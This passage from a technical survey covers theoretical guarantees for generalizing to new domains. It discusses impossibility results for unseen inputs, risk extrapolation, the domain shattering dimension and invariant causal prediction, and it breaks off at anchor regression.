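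The proof takes three labellings from the class. There are only two labels, so at least two of the three labellings agree on each input. Some pair must therefore agree on infinitely many inputs. If all the training inputs come from that set, the data can't distinguish the two labellings, however many examples there are.

The result has also been proved for random samples, with a target that gives positive probability to every input. For some training distribution with infinitely many inputs and some error level ε > 0, every learner at every sample size has a labelling in the class for which its target error exceeds ε with probability at least one half.

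Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of labellings and how the inputs are divided into training and target inputs. For example, dividing strings by length works well when the correct labels come from a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of s states. They cite a result by Chen, Ma and Li (2025) that the labels of all strings up to length 2s − 2 determine the labels of all longer strings. For ten states, length 18 is enough. If training covers the inputs in a different order, there can be no limit on how much more data the same class requires. So a proof that a model generalizes from short problems to long ones doesn't show that it generalizes from easy problems to hard ones.

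A classifier with no training errors can fail on the target even when the target's inputs are similar to the training inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample, shown here with 1,000 points per domain. The training and target inputs alternate along a line. Every training input has label 0 and every target input has label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so shared labelling holds. The share of points that fall in any given interval differs between the domains by at most 0.001, so the divergence measured on intervals is only 0.002. Yet a classifier that outputs 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and makes no training errors, is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

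This is consistent with the additive bounds, because they also require the class to contain a predictor that does well on both domains, and no threshold does. The paper proves that similar inputs and such a predictor are both necessary for a general guarantee, even when shared labelling holds and the learner has unlabelled target data. It also describes pairs of problems with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting the training sample to resemble the target greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other.

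### Assumptions that reach beyond the support

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the usual assumptions about extrapolation into three groups. The first is that a formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. The second is that a property such as monotonicity or periodicity carries over to new inputs. The third is that the data follow a mechanism, such as a law of physics. Many methods make such assumptions implicitly. Tree-based predictors, for example, continue with a constant value beyond the data.

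Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that the function's slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes it has inside. Suppose average blood pressure is 130 at age 60, and between ages 40 and 60 it rises by 0.2 to 0.8 units a year. The assumption then puts the average between 132 and 138 at age 70 and between 136 and 154 at age 90. They show that functions satisfying the assumption can come arbitrarily close to these limits, at least on a closed and bounded range of inputs, so a narrower interval would need a stronger assumption. Data from people aged 40 to 60 can't show whether the assumption holds at 90.

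*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) assumes that the outcome is g(x + noise) instead of g(x) + noise. Outcomes at the edge of the observed range then depend on g slightly beyond the edge, so they contain some information about g there. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) represents a new input as a training input plus a difference, and predicts from both. A robot might use this to reach for a goal outside its training range. The method works if the effect of the difference carries over from training, which is again an assumption about the labelling.

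### Outside the hull but inside the support

Things are much better when the target is outside the hull but all its inputs occur in training. A penalty bound can then apply. It is also possible to combine such a bound with the limit for unseen inputs. Take any mixture D_λ that includes every training domain, let c be the largest ratio of the target's density to the mixture's on S, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. Under shared labelling,

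$$R_T(h)\le c\,R_{D_\lambda}(h)+q.$$

The first term covers the inputs in S, and the second counts every other input as an error. With a training risk of 1%, c = 3 and q = 5%, the target risk is at most 8%. By the two-labellings argument, no learner could guarantee less than 2.5%. A guarantee can therefore still be useful when the target contains a few unseen inputs, provided their share can be bounded. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) also gives a bound that includes a measure of the lack of overlap between supports, and applies it to the features that a network learns.

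A predictor can still have high risk on a target inside the support, because c can be very large. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that any fixed predictor has high risk on some distribution. For example, if a predictor errs on 1% of the training inputs, its risk is 100% on a target consisting only of those inputs, with c = 100.

More examples can help distinguish two labellings only if the inputs on which they disagree have positive probability in training. If those inputs make up 0.1% of the training distribution, about 3,000 examples will include at least one of them with 95% probability. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that when the class is finite and training gives every input positive probability, enough examples make the risk on any fixed target as small as desired.

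A million more records from the first two hospitals would therefore not help answer the question about thirty-year-olds. A third hospital would help only if it treats thirty-year-olds, so a second children's hospital would not be enough. More domains help if they supply the missing inputs, which is presumably why Albuquerque and colleagues stress the diversity of the training domains as well as the amount of data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes somewhat less than full coverage of the inputs, requiring only that the training domains together cover every value of the factors that determine the label. A purple 7 could then be new as an image as long as its shape is familiar, provided that colour has no influence on the label.

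Even inside the support, learning can require an unrealistic amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the amount can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small class contains a perfect predictor for the target. Suppose training draws evenly from a trillion inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, in no recognizable pattern. The target contains either only the inputs labelled 1 or only those labelled 0. The density ratio is never above 2, and a constant prediction is perfect on the target. But to find out which constant is right, a learner with unlabelled target data must find an input that occurs in both samples, which typically takes about a million examples. The penalty bound still holds, but it starts from a predictor with low training risk, which nobody could get without labelling most of the trillion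 inputs.

### Extrapolating with negative weights

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go beyond the hull by allowing negative weights, down to −α, as long as all the weights still add up to 1. The idea is that differences between the training domains might show the direction in which future domains will differ, perhaps by more. For k training domains, the worst case has a simple formula:

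$$\max_{\substack{\sum_i\lambda_i=1\\ \lambda_i\ge-\alpha}}\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(h)=(1+k\alpha)\max_iR_{D_i}(h)-\alpha\sum_iR_{D_i}(h).$$

Setting α = 0 gives worst-case training. With α = 1 and training risks of 2% and 10%, the result is 3 × 10% − 12% = 18%, which corresponds to a weight of 2 on the worse domain and −1 on the better one.

In some cases 18% is the risk on a real domain. Suppose the predictor errs only on input b, which makes up 2% of domain 1 and 10% of domain 2. Then 2D_2 − D_1 is a valid distribution in which b makes up 18%. Any target that is a valid distribution and equals a combination with these weights has risk at most 18%, because risk is linear. This doesn't require shared labelling.

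But the combination often isn't a distribution. If domain 1 contains only book reviews and domain 2 only film reviews, 2D_2 − D_1 gives films a probability of 200% and books −100%. No website can have that composition, so 18% is not the risk on any domain. Swapping the weights gives 2 × 2% − 10% = −6%, which can't be an error rate. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that negative probabilities can occur. For the normal domains N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), every negative weight produces them, because the density becomes negative far enough out in one of the tails. The method then covers no valid domain beyond the ordinary mixtures, so no choice of α makes it cover N(2, 1).

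A weighted sum of the training domains, even a valid one, assigns probability 0 to any input that has probability 0 in all of them. The 18% figure therefore doesn't bound the risk on targets outside the training support. It also doesn't bound the risk on every target inside it, since a target consisting only of b would have a risk of 100%.

Negative weights also magnify measurement errors. If each training risk is off by one point, the combination with weights 2 and −1 can be off by three.

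Training with risk extrapolation favours predictors whose risks are similar across domains, even if some or all of those risks are higher. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red and green, shows why this can be useful. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Green digits belong to the second class 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A rule based on colour alone has training risks of 20% and 10%, while the best rule based on shape has a risk of 25% in every domain. Worst-case training selects the colour rule because its highest training risk, 20%, is below 25%. With α = 1, the colour rule's extrapolated risk is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is above 25%, so risk extrapolation selects the shape rule.

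The test domain here is a valid combination, with a weight of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second. The colour rule's risk there is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. Few real changes are likely to follow such a simple line. In the experiment, the networks reached the following accuracies on the test domain, although some of the figures came from tuning on that domain:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
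|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1% |
| Worst-case training | 22.3% |
| Risk extrapolation, worst-case form | 66.1% |
| Risk extrapolation, variance form | 68.7% |

The variance form adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks, which Krueger and colleagues found simpler and more stable. On four datasets from DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks for unseen domains, it did about as well as ordinary training. On PACS, for example, its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. A known weakness is that if one domain has noisier labels than the others, no predictor can do well there, and equalizing the risks only makes predictions worse elsewhere.

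### A game with many rounds

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether extrapolation in this sense is harder than staying inside the hull. In a one-round game, the learner picks a predictor and an adversary then picks the weights. The adversary's best choice always puts −α on every domain except one, so with k training domains there are only k cases. There are also k cases within the hull, one for each training domain, so the one-round game doesn't show much of a difference.

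In their repeated game, the adversary picks a new combination in each of N rounds, and regret again compares the learner with the best single predictor in hindsight. The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If the adversary may use only mixtures, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows like log N. Empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training on everything seen so far, achieves this rate. The lower bound depends on how much the domains pull the predictor in different directions, but not directly on how many domains there are.

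Negative weights change the result considerably. If the adversary can see the learner's current parameters before choosing, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than N, so the average regret per round need not shrink. The proof uses two domains and a single parameter β. For α = 1, the losses are β² on one domain and β⁴ + β²/2 on the other, and weights of 2 and −1 give

$$2\beta^2-\Big(\beta^4+\frac{\beta^2}2\Big)=\frac32\beta^2-\beta^4.$$

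When the learner's β is between −1 and 1, the adversary plays this combination. The learner's loss is then at least 0, while β = 2 would have given −10. Otherwise the adversary plays β², and the learner's loss is at least 1, while β = 0 would have given 0. One of these two fixed choices ends up with far less loss than the learner.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then weaken the adversary by making it fix the whole sequence in advance. Making the average regret shrink towards zero is still NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Their proof encodes a known hard graph problem, finding the largest set of nodes with no two connected, in the choice of predictor. With unlimited computation, a noisy variant of ordinary training achieves regret of order √N, and no learner can guarantee a lower order. This variant adds a random linear term to the sum of past losses and minimizes the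 result, which requires a subroutine that can minimize non-convex functions.

They describe the statistical gap between log N and √N regret as not too large. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per round to 0.01 takes about 650 rounds with log N regret and 10,000 with √N regret. That difference is modest compared with the exponential gap in computing time, but it would matter to anyone who sees a few new domains a year.

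In both versions, ordinary training or its noisy variant is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case rate, though another method may do better on a particular sequence. This result is compatible with ordinary training's 17.1% on Colored MNIST, because the network was tested on the reversed colours once, with no chance to retrain, while regret measures how well a learner does after many rounds of feedback.

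The hardness results also depend on combinations that are not domains. The value of −10 above is impossible for a loss that is never negative. If the loss is strongly convex on every example, its average over any real distribution is also strongly convex, but the combinations used in these proofs are not strongly convex. If the adversary could choose only valid distributions, ordinary training would keep its log N rate under the same conditions as before. So the proofs don't show that real domains outside the hull are computationally harder than mixtures.

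Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves doubt that reweighting the training domains is the right model of extrapolation. They argue that if ordinary training is optimal under this model but often fails in practice, real changes between domains probably involve something the model leaves out. New inputs are an obvious candidate, since reweighting cannot produce them.

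## Guarantees for new domains drawn at random

A guarantee can allow for targets with unfamiliar inputs if it doesn't have to hold for every such target. Suppose the training domains D_1, …, D_k and all future domains are drawn independently from a probability distribution μ over domains. For example, each domain might be the patient population of a hospital chosen at random from all the hospitals in a country. The theorems based on this assumption bound a predictor's risk on a new domain drawn from μ, either on average or for all but a small share of draws. The learner doesn't need to know μ, and the bounds don't include a distance between the target and the training domains.

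The sample size is now k, the number of domains, which is why knowing the risk exactly on three of them guaranteed so little.

### Separate terms for domains and examples

Blanchard and colleagues proved a bound in which the two sample sizes appear separately. Their predictor receives an input x together with a sample of other inputs from the same domain. For k domains with n examples each, the difference between its average training loss and its average risk on new domains is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

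$$A\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt k}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{k}}.$$

This form of the bound is for Gaussian-type kernels and holds simultaneously for all predictors up to a given size. The constants A, B and C depend on the kernels, the loss and that size. The first term arises because the learner has only n inputs from each domain, and the others because it has only k domains. If all three constants were 1, then 100 domains with 10,000 examples each would give about 0.03 for the first term and 0.27 for the other two together, at 95% confidence. Collecting a hundred times as many examples per domain would leave the 0.27 unchanged.

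Giving the predictor a sample of the domain's inputs helps when the same input has different labels in different domains. For instance, the other reviews on a website show whether "I was asleep within ten minutes" is praise for a mattress or a complaint about a film. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the distribution of a domain's inputs determines its labelling, the best predictor of this kind does as well on almost every domain as the best predictor designed for that domain. Without this condition, as k and n grow together, their method still approaches the lowest average risk that any such predictor can achieve. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* uses the same analysis to derive guarantees for a method that learns features shared between domains.

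### One example from each domain

*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler model in which the predictor sees only x. The paper points out that average risk over domains equals risk on a single distribution, sampled by drawing a domain and then an example from it. A learner who keeps one example from each training domain has independent draws from this distribution, so every guarantee for ordinary learning applies. If a class needs 10,000 examples in ordinary learning, 10,000 domains with one example each are enough here.

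Garg and colleagues found this argument unsatisfying because it ignores all the other examples. They looked for problems in which more examples per domain can reduce the error without more domains. One such problem is choosing which features to use. A road-sign classifier may predict signs well from latitude and longitude within Florida, because signs rarely move, but these features don't help in another state. Their algorithm keeps only the features that correlate strongly with the label in every training domain.

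The proof that this works relies on two assumptions. The useful features determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain, and every other feature is unreliable, meaning that its correlation with the label is weak in more than 10% of domains. An unreliable feature then looks reliable in all k training domains with probability below 0.9^k. With 1,000 unreliable features and accurately measured correlations, 110 training domains keep the chance of selecting any unreliable feature below 1%. Lowering the classifier's error further takes more examples per domain but no more domains.

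They tested a variant on web pages from computer science departments, where the task was to tell faculty pages from student pages. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on pages from 100 others. One of the words most strongly associated with student pages was "19", because at some universities the pages had been downloaded at 7 p.m. and the files recorded the time. The variant penalizes words whose correlation with the page type differs between universities, and it generally had lower test error than choosing words by overall correlation.

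Knowing which examples share a domain can also make learning computationally easier. Suppose each domain has its own rate of wrong labels, always below one half. Garg and colleagues train a separate classifier in each domain, use it to relabel one held-out example, and then learn from the relabeled examples. This algorithm is efficient whenever the class can be learned efficiently with a single noise rate.

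### Low risk on average and on nearly every domain

A low average risk implies low risk on most domains only when the average is well below the risk one can tolerate. By Markov's inequality, the share of domains with risk above τ is at most the average risk divided by τ. An average of 1% means at most 10% of domains have a risk above 10%, but an average of 25% allows up to 83% to have a risk above 30%.

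Dwork and colleagues illustrate the difference with two predictors. A steady predictor errs on 30% of inputs in every domain, while an uneven one makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of inputs in the rest. Ordinary training picks the uneven predictor because its average risk is lower, at 25%. But if the highest acceptable risk is 30%, the uneven predictor exceeds that limit in half of the domains, while the steady one stays within it in every domain.

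One example per domain may not be enough to detect the problem. Compare the uneven predictor with another that errs on 25% of inputs in every domain. If nothing in the inputs shows which kind of domain they came from, each predictor is wrong on a quarter of the single examples, and we can't tell the predictors apart from these examples. With two examples per domain, the uneven predictor gets both wrong in 12.5% of domains and the other predictor in 6.25%. Garg and colleagues' shortcut therefore works for average risk but not, in general, for risk on nearly every domain.

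### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains a learner must sample to find a predictor with risk at most τ on all but a fraction γ of new domains. They assume that, for some margin α, a predictor in the class H has risk at most τ − α on every domain that μ can produce. For example, if τ is 30% and α is 5%, that predictor has risk at most 25% on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

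The answer depends on how freely the predictors in H can have low risk on some domains and high risk on others. A set of domains is *shattered* if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in H has risk below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The *domain shattering dimension*, g, is the size of the largest shattered set.

Suppose a medical test gives a reading of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each predictor diagnoses illness at or above some cutoff. At hospital A, 60% of patients are healthy with a reading of 0 and 40% are ill with a reading of 2. At hospital B, 60% are healthy with a reading of 0, 20% are ill with a reading of 1, and 20% are healthy with a reading of 3. The error rates are:

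| Cutoff | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

With τ = 30% and α = 5%, an error rate counts as low if it is below 25% and as high if it is above 30%. All four combinations of low and high occur, so the two hospitals are shattered. A learner may need to sample both hospitals, because success at hospital A can't be used to predict success at hospital B. No set of three domains can be shattered, because that would take eight different predictors and there are only four. If α rises to 15%, only error rates below 15% count as low. No cutoff has an error rate that low at hospital B, so the dimension falls to 1.

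The dimension can be small even for a very complex class. For example, if all predictors in H have equal risk within each domain, the dimension is at most zero and there is nothing to learn from sampling domains.

### How many domains are enough

The algorithm is worst-case training on the k sampled domains. It requires an estimate of every predictor's risk on each sampled domain to within some ε, which takes on the order of (d + ln(k/δ))/ε² examples per domain for a class of VC dimension d. If some predictor in H has risk at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained predictor ĥ satisfies

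$$\Pr_{D\sim\mu}\big[R_D(\hat h)>\tau\big]\le O\!\left(\frac{g\log^2k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}\right).$$

The proof treats each domain as a single example. Each predictor gives a domain the label 1 if its risk there is above τ, the label 0 if its risk is below τ − α, and no label in between. The domain shattering dimension is the VC dimension of these partial labellings. Worst-case training returns a predictor that gives all k sampled domains the label 0. The rest of the proof shows that a predictor that fails on many domains is unlikely to pass on all the sampled ones.

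To do this, Dwork and colleagues imagine drawing another k domains and splitting the 2k domains at random into two halves. If a predictor fails on a substantial share of the 2k domains, the chance that every failure lands in the second half is exponentially small in k. They add up these chances over all distinct patterns of success and failure. A known result on partial labellings limits the number of patterns to about k^{g log k}, and the logarithm of this number gives the factor g log² k.

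A cutoff that fails (has an error rate above 30%) at more than 10% of hospitals passes at all k randomly drawn hospitals with probability below 0.9^k. The probability that any of the four cutoffs does so is below 4 × 0.9^k, which is less than 5% when k = 42. So if a cutoff has an error rate of at most 30% at each of 42 randomly drawn hospitals, we can be 95% confident that the same holds at 90% or more of all hospitals.

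The bound on the share of bad domains shrinks like 1/k, so halving it takes about twice as many training domains. Halving the error bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an estimated average takes four times as many. The rate is faster here because the chosen predictor doesn't fail on any of the sampled domains.

Worst-case training does not use τ or α, so a single trained predictor has a range of guarantees. A higher threshold τ gives a larger margin and usually a smaller share of bad domains.

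Dwork and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, the share of bad domains can be of order (g + log(1/δ))/k, which matches the upper bound except for the factor log² k. They pair each shattered domain with another on which predictors in H do well exactly when they do badly on the original. The distribution μ includes one domain from each pair, and the learner finds out which one only by sampling it. If μ gives these domains a total probability of 4γ, about 4γk of the k draws come from them. The learner has to guess for the pairs it has not sampled, so it needs at least on the order of g/γ draws.

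The match is qualified because the lower bound applies to a somewhat stricter threshold, below 26.3% when τ = 30% and α = 5%, and requires adding the partner domains and one very easy domain to the original family. Some addition of this kind is necessary. If no two domains share any inputs, a learner who knows the family can combine the best answers for each domain without sampling any domains, even though the dimension may be large.

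### The link to VC dimension

A class's domain shattering dimension can exceed its VC dimension. For example, cutoffs on a line have VC dimension 1, but they shattered two hospitals. Dwork and colleagues show that a class with VC dimension d has a domain shattering dimension of at most the order of d log(1/α), and that some classes reach this limit.

The upper limit follows from counting. If g domains are shattered, there must be 2^g predictors, one for each way of dividing them into successes and failures. Any two of these predictors differ in risk by more than α on at least one domain. Now replace each domain with a sample of about g/α² labelled points, which is enough to preserve all of these risks to within α/2. Any two of the predictors must still have different error rates on at least one sample, so they label the points differently. There are about g²/α² points in total. By the Sauer–Shelah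 lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways when N ≥ d. Hence

$$2^g\le\left(\frac{e\,g^2}{d\,\alpha^2}\right)^{d},$$

up to constants. Taking logarithms gives g of order d log(1/α).

Cutoffs on a line show why the logarithm is needed. Shattering g domains takes 2^g cutoffs, and as the cutoff moves along the line, the risk on some domains must switch between low and high many times. Each switch uses up some of the domain's probability, so more switches mean a smaller change in risk at each one. With up to 2^g switches, the construction has a margin α of roughly 1/2^{g+2}, so g can be about log₂(1/α). It shatters four domains at a margin of 1% and seven at 0.1%. Using d separate copies of the line multiplies these numbers by d.

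For a fixed margin, every class learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable from a finite number of randomly drawn domains, no matter how many domains exist or how varied they are. But the VC dimension of a large neural network can be in the millions, and a bound that requires millions of domains is of little use.

The domain shattering dimension is much smaller if the domains fall into a few kinds. Suppose there are c representative domains, and every domain is close to one of them, meaning that any predictor with risk at most τ on either domain has risks on the two that differ by at most α/2. The dimension is then at most c, whatever the VC dimension. This could make the guarantee practical, although the similarity has to hold for the whole class H. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension is generally difficult to compute, and they leave open whether a predictor that adapts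 to unlabelled target data, as Blanchard and colleagues' does, could work with fewer training domains.

### Bounds from late 2026

Wang and colleagues' theory of Rademacher complexity bounds the average risk on new domains. It assumes random draws from a restricted set of domains, shared labelling, and a representation space with positive curvature, as on a sphere. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the average risk exceeds the average training loss by at most

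$$2\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{dom}}+\frac{2q}{k}\sum_i\hat{\mathcal R}_i+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{kK}}\right).$$

The first term is Rademacher complexity with whole domains in place of examples, and the second comes from the ordinary complexity within each domain. K is a lower bound on the curvature, and C is the largest allowed value of d_2 between a domain and the average domain. The first term can be substantial even with unlimited data from each domain. It is at least α if the class shatters the k training domains with margin α.

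Curvature affects only the constant in the last term, which still shrinks like 1/√k. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard argument gives a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/k) without curvature. The curved version gives a tighter limit on how much one domain can change the result only when K exceeds 8(C − 1). With twenty equally likely domains that share no inputs, C is 20, so K would have to exceed 152.

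In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that higher curvature and more training domains usually went with a smaller gap between test and training error. They used PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, which each have four hand-picked domains. The results support these trends but can't test a probability statement about random draws.

The paper also restates an earlier bound by Gouk and others, with a confidence term that shrinks with the total number of examples kn. That version can't be correct. A counterexample is a single predictor that is always right in half of all domains and always wrong in the rest. Its average risk is 50%, but if only one domain is sampled, half the time the predictor makes no errors on the sample, even with a million examples. The complexity terms are zero for a single predictor, and with that many examples the confidence term is below 1% at 95% confidence, while the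 actual gap is 50 points.

Two other papers treat the training domains as fixed rather than random. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a minimum number of examples per domain, which falls as the number of domains rises but never below a fixed level. The underlying theorem bounds the average amount by which one predictor's training loss exceeds that of each domain's own best predictor. These best predictors may differ, and the bound goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

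This fails when two domains contain the same single input, labelled 1 in one domain and 0 in the other, because every predictor then has an average excess loss of 1/2. The proof assumes that the best predictor for the pooled data has a training loss no higher than the average achieved by separate predictors for each domain, but its loss is generally at least as high as that average. Even a correct upper bound on the loss would show only that a sample size is sufficient, not necessary. Garg and colleagues' argument shows that one example per domain can be enough for low average risk.

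*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bases its guarantee on stability, meaning how little a predictor's average training loss changes when one training domain is replaced. Its key inequality greatly understates the probability of large sampling errors. Suppose ten domains have one example each, and each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inequality gives an upper bound of e^{−20}, about two in a billion, on the probability that the average loss is at least 0.6, but the true probability is 38%. The paper's later bounds for regularized training rely on this inequality, so they don't establish the guarantee.

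Both of Zheng's generalization bounds also include a distance between the target and the training domains. This distance can be large even when the target is almost identical to one training domain, because it is averaged over all of them. If losses are at most 1 and there are two training domains that share no inputs, the distance adds about 1.18 to the bound in the stability paper, which makes the bound useless.

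### Rare kinds of domain

Random sampling can easily miss a rare kind of domain. If 5% of hospitals are of some kind, 20 independently drawn training hospitals include none of them with probability 0.95^20 ≈ 36%. It takes 59 draws to bring this below 5%. In a proof about decision trees, Garg and colleagues calculate how much a missing kind with probability p adds to the expected risk if the predictor is always wrong there:

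$$p(1-p)^k.$$

For p = 5% and k = 20, this is 1.8%. That may be acceptable on average, but every prediction could be wrong at a hospital of the missing kind. The guarantee applies before the target hospital is known. Once the target is known to be of an unfamiliar kind, the impossibility argument for unseen inputs may apply.

Many rare kinds of domain can together make up most of the distribution. If there are 100 equally common kinds, a new domain has an 82% chance of belonging to a kind not seen in 20 training domains, and a 37% chance even with 100 training domains. Success then depends on how well the predictor transfers between kinds. If it has to learn each kind separately, it may need hundreds of training domains.

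### When the training domains are not random draws

Blanchard and colleagues define a probability distribution over all possible domains using the standard mathematical structure on the space of probability distributions, although Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* that such a distribution lacks a rigorous definition. The more serious problem in practice is that developers rarely choose their training domains at random.

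Dwork and colleagues wanted to transfer research from well-funded medical institutions to remote communities. But if all the training data come from those institutions, the theorem doesn't cover remote clinics, because they had no chance of being drawn. The universities in Garg and colleagues' experiment may have a similar problem. Faculty pages made up 20% to 24% of the pages at each of the four training universities but 47% of the test pages, and Garg and colleagues' feature-selection theorem requires this share to be the same in every domain.

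Limited selection of the training domains weakens the guarantee as a density ratio weakens a bound on risk. Suppose no group of domains is more than c times as likely among future targets as it was in the process that selected the training domains. If the predictor fails on a share γ of domains from that process, it fails on at most cγ of the future ones. For example, suppose rural clinics make up 2% of the clinics that were likely to share data and 40% of those that will use the predictor. Then c is at least 20, and a predictor that fails at 5% of the clinics likely to share data could still fail at every rural clinic. If the selection process excluded rural clinics entirely, c is infinite.

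The draws also have to be independent. Twenty hospitals that belong to four chains may provide little more information than four hospitals if each chain uses the same equipment and procedures at all its hospitals. The chance of missing a kind that accounts for 5% of chains is then 81%, instead of the 36% for 20 independent draws.

Even a random sample describes only the distribution at the time of sampling. If hospitals later switch to a new scanner, future domains come from a different distribution, and the original guarantee no longer applies. Testing on held-out hospitals from the original sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them used the new scanner. Testing on the most recently collected domains can detect a change that has already started, but not a future one.

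## Assumptions about causes that extend guarantees to new domains

A guarantee can still hold after a change, such as a new scanner or treatment policy, if the predictor relies only on features whose relation to the label stays the same. Knowing what causes the label can help identify these features.

Suppose the task is to predict how severe a patient's illness is (Y) from the patient's exposure to a toxin (X₁) and the dose of painkillers the doctors prescribed (X₂). Exposure causes the illness, and the doctors choose the dose after seeing how ill the patient is. In suitable units,

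$$Y=X_1+N_1,\qquad X_2=cY+N_2,$$

where X₁, N₁ and N₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c describes a hospital's prescribing policy. It is 1 in one training hospital and 2 in the other. With the squared loss, the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has risk

$$(1-a-bc)^2+(1-bc)^2+b^2.$$

The table compares three predictors in the training hospitals and in a new hospital that prescribes much more freely:

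| Predictor | c = 1 | c = 2 | New hospital, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone: X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least squares on the pooled data: 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ | 0.56 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Worst-case training: 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.50 |

On every mixture of the training hospitals, both predictors that use the dose beat the one that uses exposure alone. In the new hospital they do far worse, and their risk grows roughly in proportion to c² as prescriptions increase. The density-ratio bounds don't help because the label probabilities for a given exposure and dose depend on c, so the assumption of shared labelling fails.

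The risk of X₁ is 1 for every c, provided that the equation for Y still holds. If patients in the new hospital have exposures beyond the training range, the linear relationship must also hold for those exposures. This assumption avoids the impossibility argument by excluding labellings that agree in training but differ elsewhere. If the assumption is slightly false, the increase in risk depends on how large the exposures are. For example, if severity rises by 1.1 units per unit of exposure in the new hospital, the risk is 1.01 when the mean square exposure is 1, but 2 when it is 100.

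Despite its guarantee, the predictor that uses exposure alone has a higher risk than the pooled predictor whenever c is between about 0.46 and 3.54, so ignoring the dose lowers risk only if the policy changes a lot.

### Testing which features are stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use tests to find stable features. They assume that some set S* of features predicts Y through the same linear equation in every domain. The noise must have the same distribution in every domain and be independent of the features in S*, but the distribution of the features may change in any way. The direct causes of Y form such a set if the true equations are linear, no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, and the differences between domains don't act directly on Y.

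The method

1. takes every subset of the features and tests whether one regression fits all the training domains, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors;
2. discards the subsets that the test rejects at level α, say 5%;
3. returns the features that belong to all the remaining subsets.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature the method returns belongs to S*. This is because the test rejects S* with probability at most α, and whenever S* is not rejected, the features common to all subsets that are not rejected must belong to S*. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

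In the painkiller example, a regression on dose alone has a coefficient of 2/3 in one hospital and 4/9 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects it. The test also rejects the regression on both features. It rejects neither exposure alone nor the empty set, which passes because severity has the same distribution in both hospitals. The empty set contains no features, so the method returns none. If exposure varied more in one hospital than in the other, severity would too, so the test would reject the empty set and the method would return exposure.

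Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the direct causes in a linear model with Gaussian noise if separate experiments change each feature. Two domains are enough if the noise in all the features changes at random between them.

The 1 − α guarantee limits false discoveries but does not bound risk. If the method misses a cause, a regression on the returned features may still change between domains. If it finds all of S*, the true regression on these features has risk equal to the noise variance in every domain where the assumption holds, no matter how far the features shift.

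Training data can refute this assumption. If the test rejects every subset, either the assumption is false or an event with probability at most α has occurred. Even if a subset passes the test in the training hospitals, the assumption could fail later, for example if a new drug acts directly on the illness.

With a lot of data, even a tiny violation can lead the test to reject every subset. The method then returns nothing, so it makes no false claims but identifies no causes. Worse, the test may reject the true causes but accept a set that includes other features. Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the returned features are still at least indirect causes, with the same probability. They also describe a version that tolerates direct changes to Y in a few domains.

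They tested the method in 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. It kept the rate of false selections at about 5% or less, while the rates for competing methods reached 40% or more. Testing every subset of features quickly becomes impractical, since 30 features have over a billion subsets. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, they selected ten candidate causes for each gene and tested sets of at most three, which left 176 subsets per gene.

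### Guarding against shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, protect against changes of a chosen size instead of unlimited ones. An *anchor* is a variable that no other variable in the model influences, such as the label of the domain. Let r = Y − bX be the prediction error and r̄ its average within a domain, with all variables centred on their overall means. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

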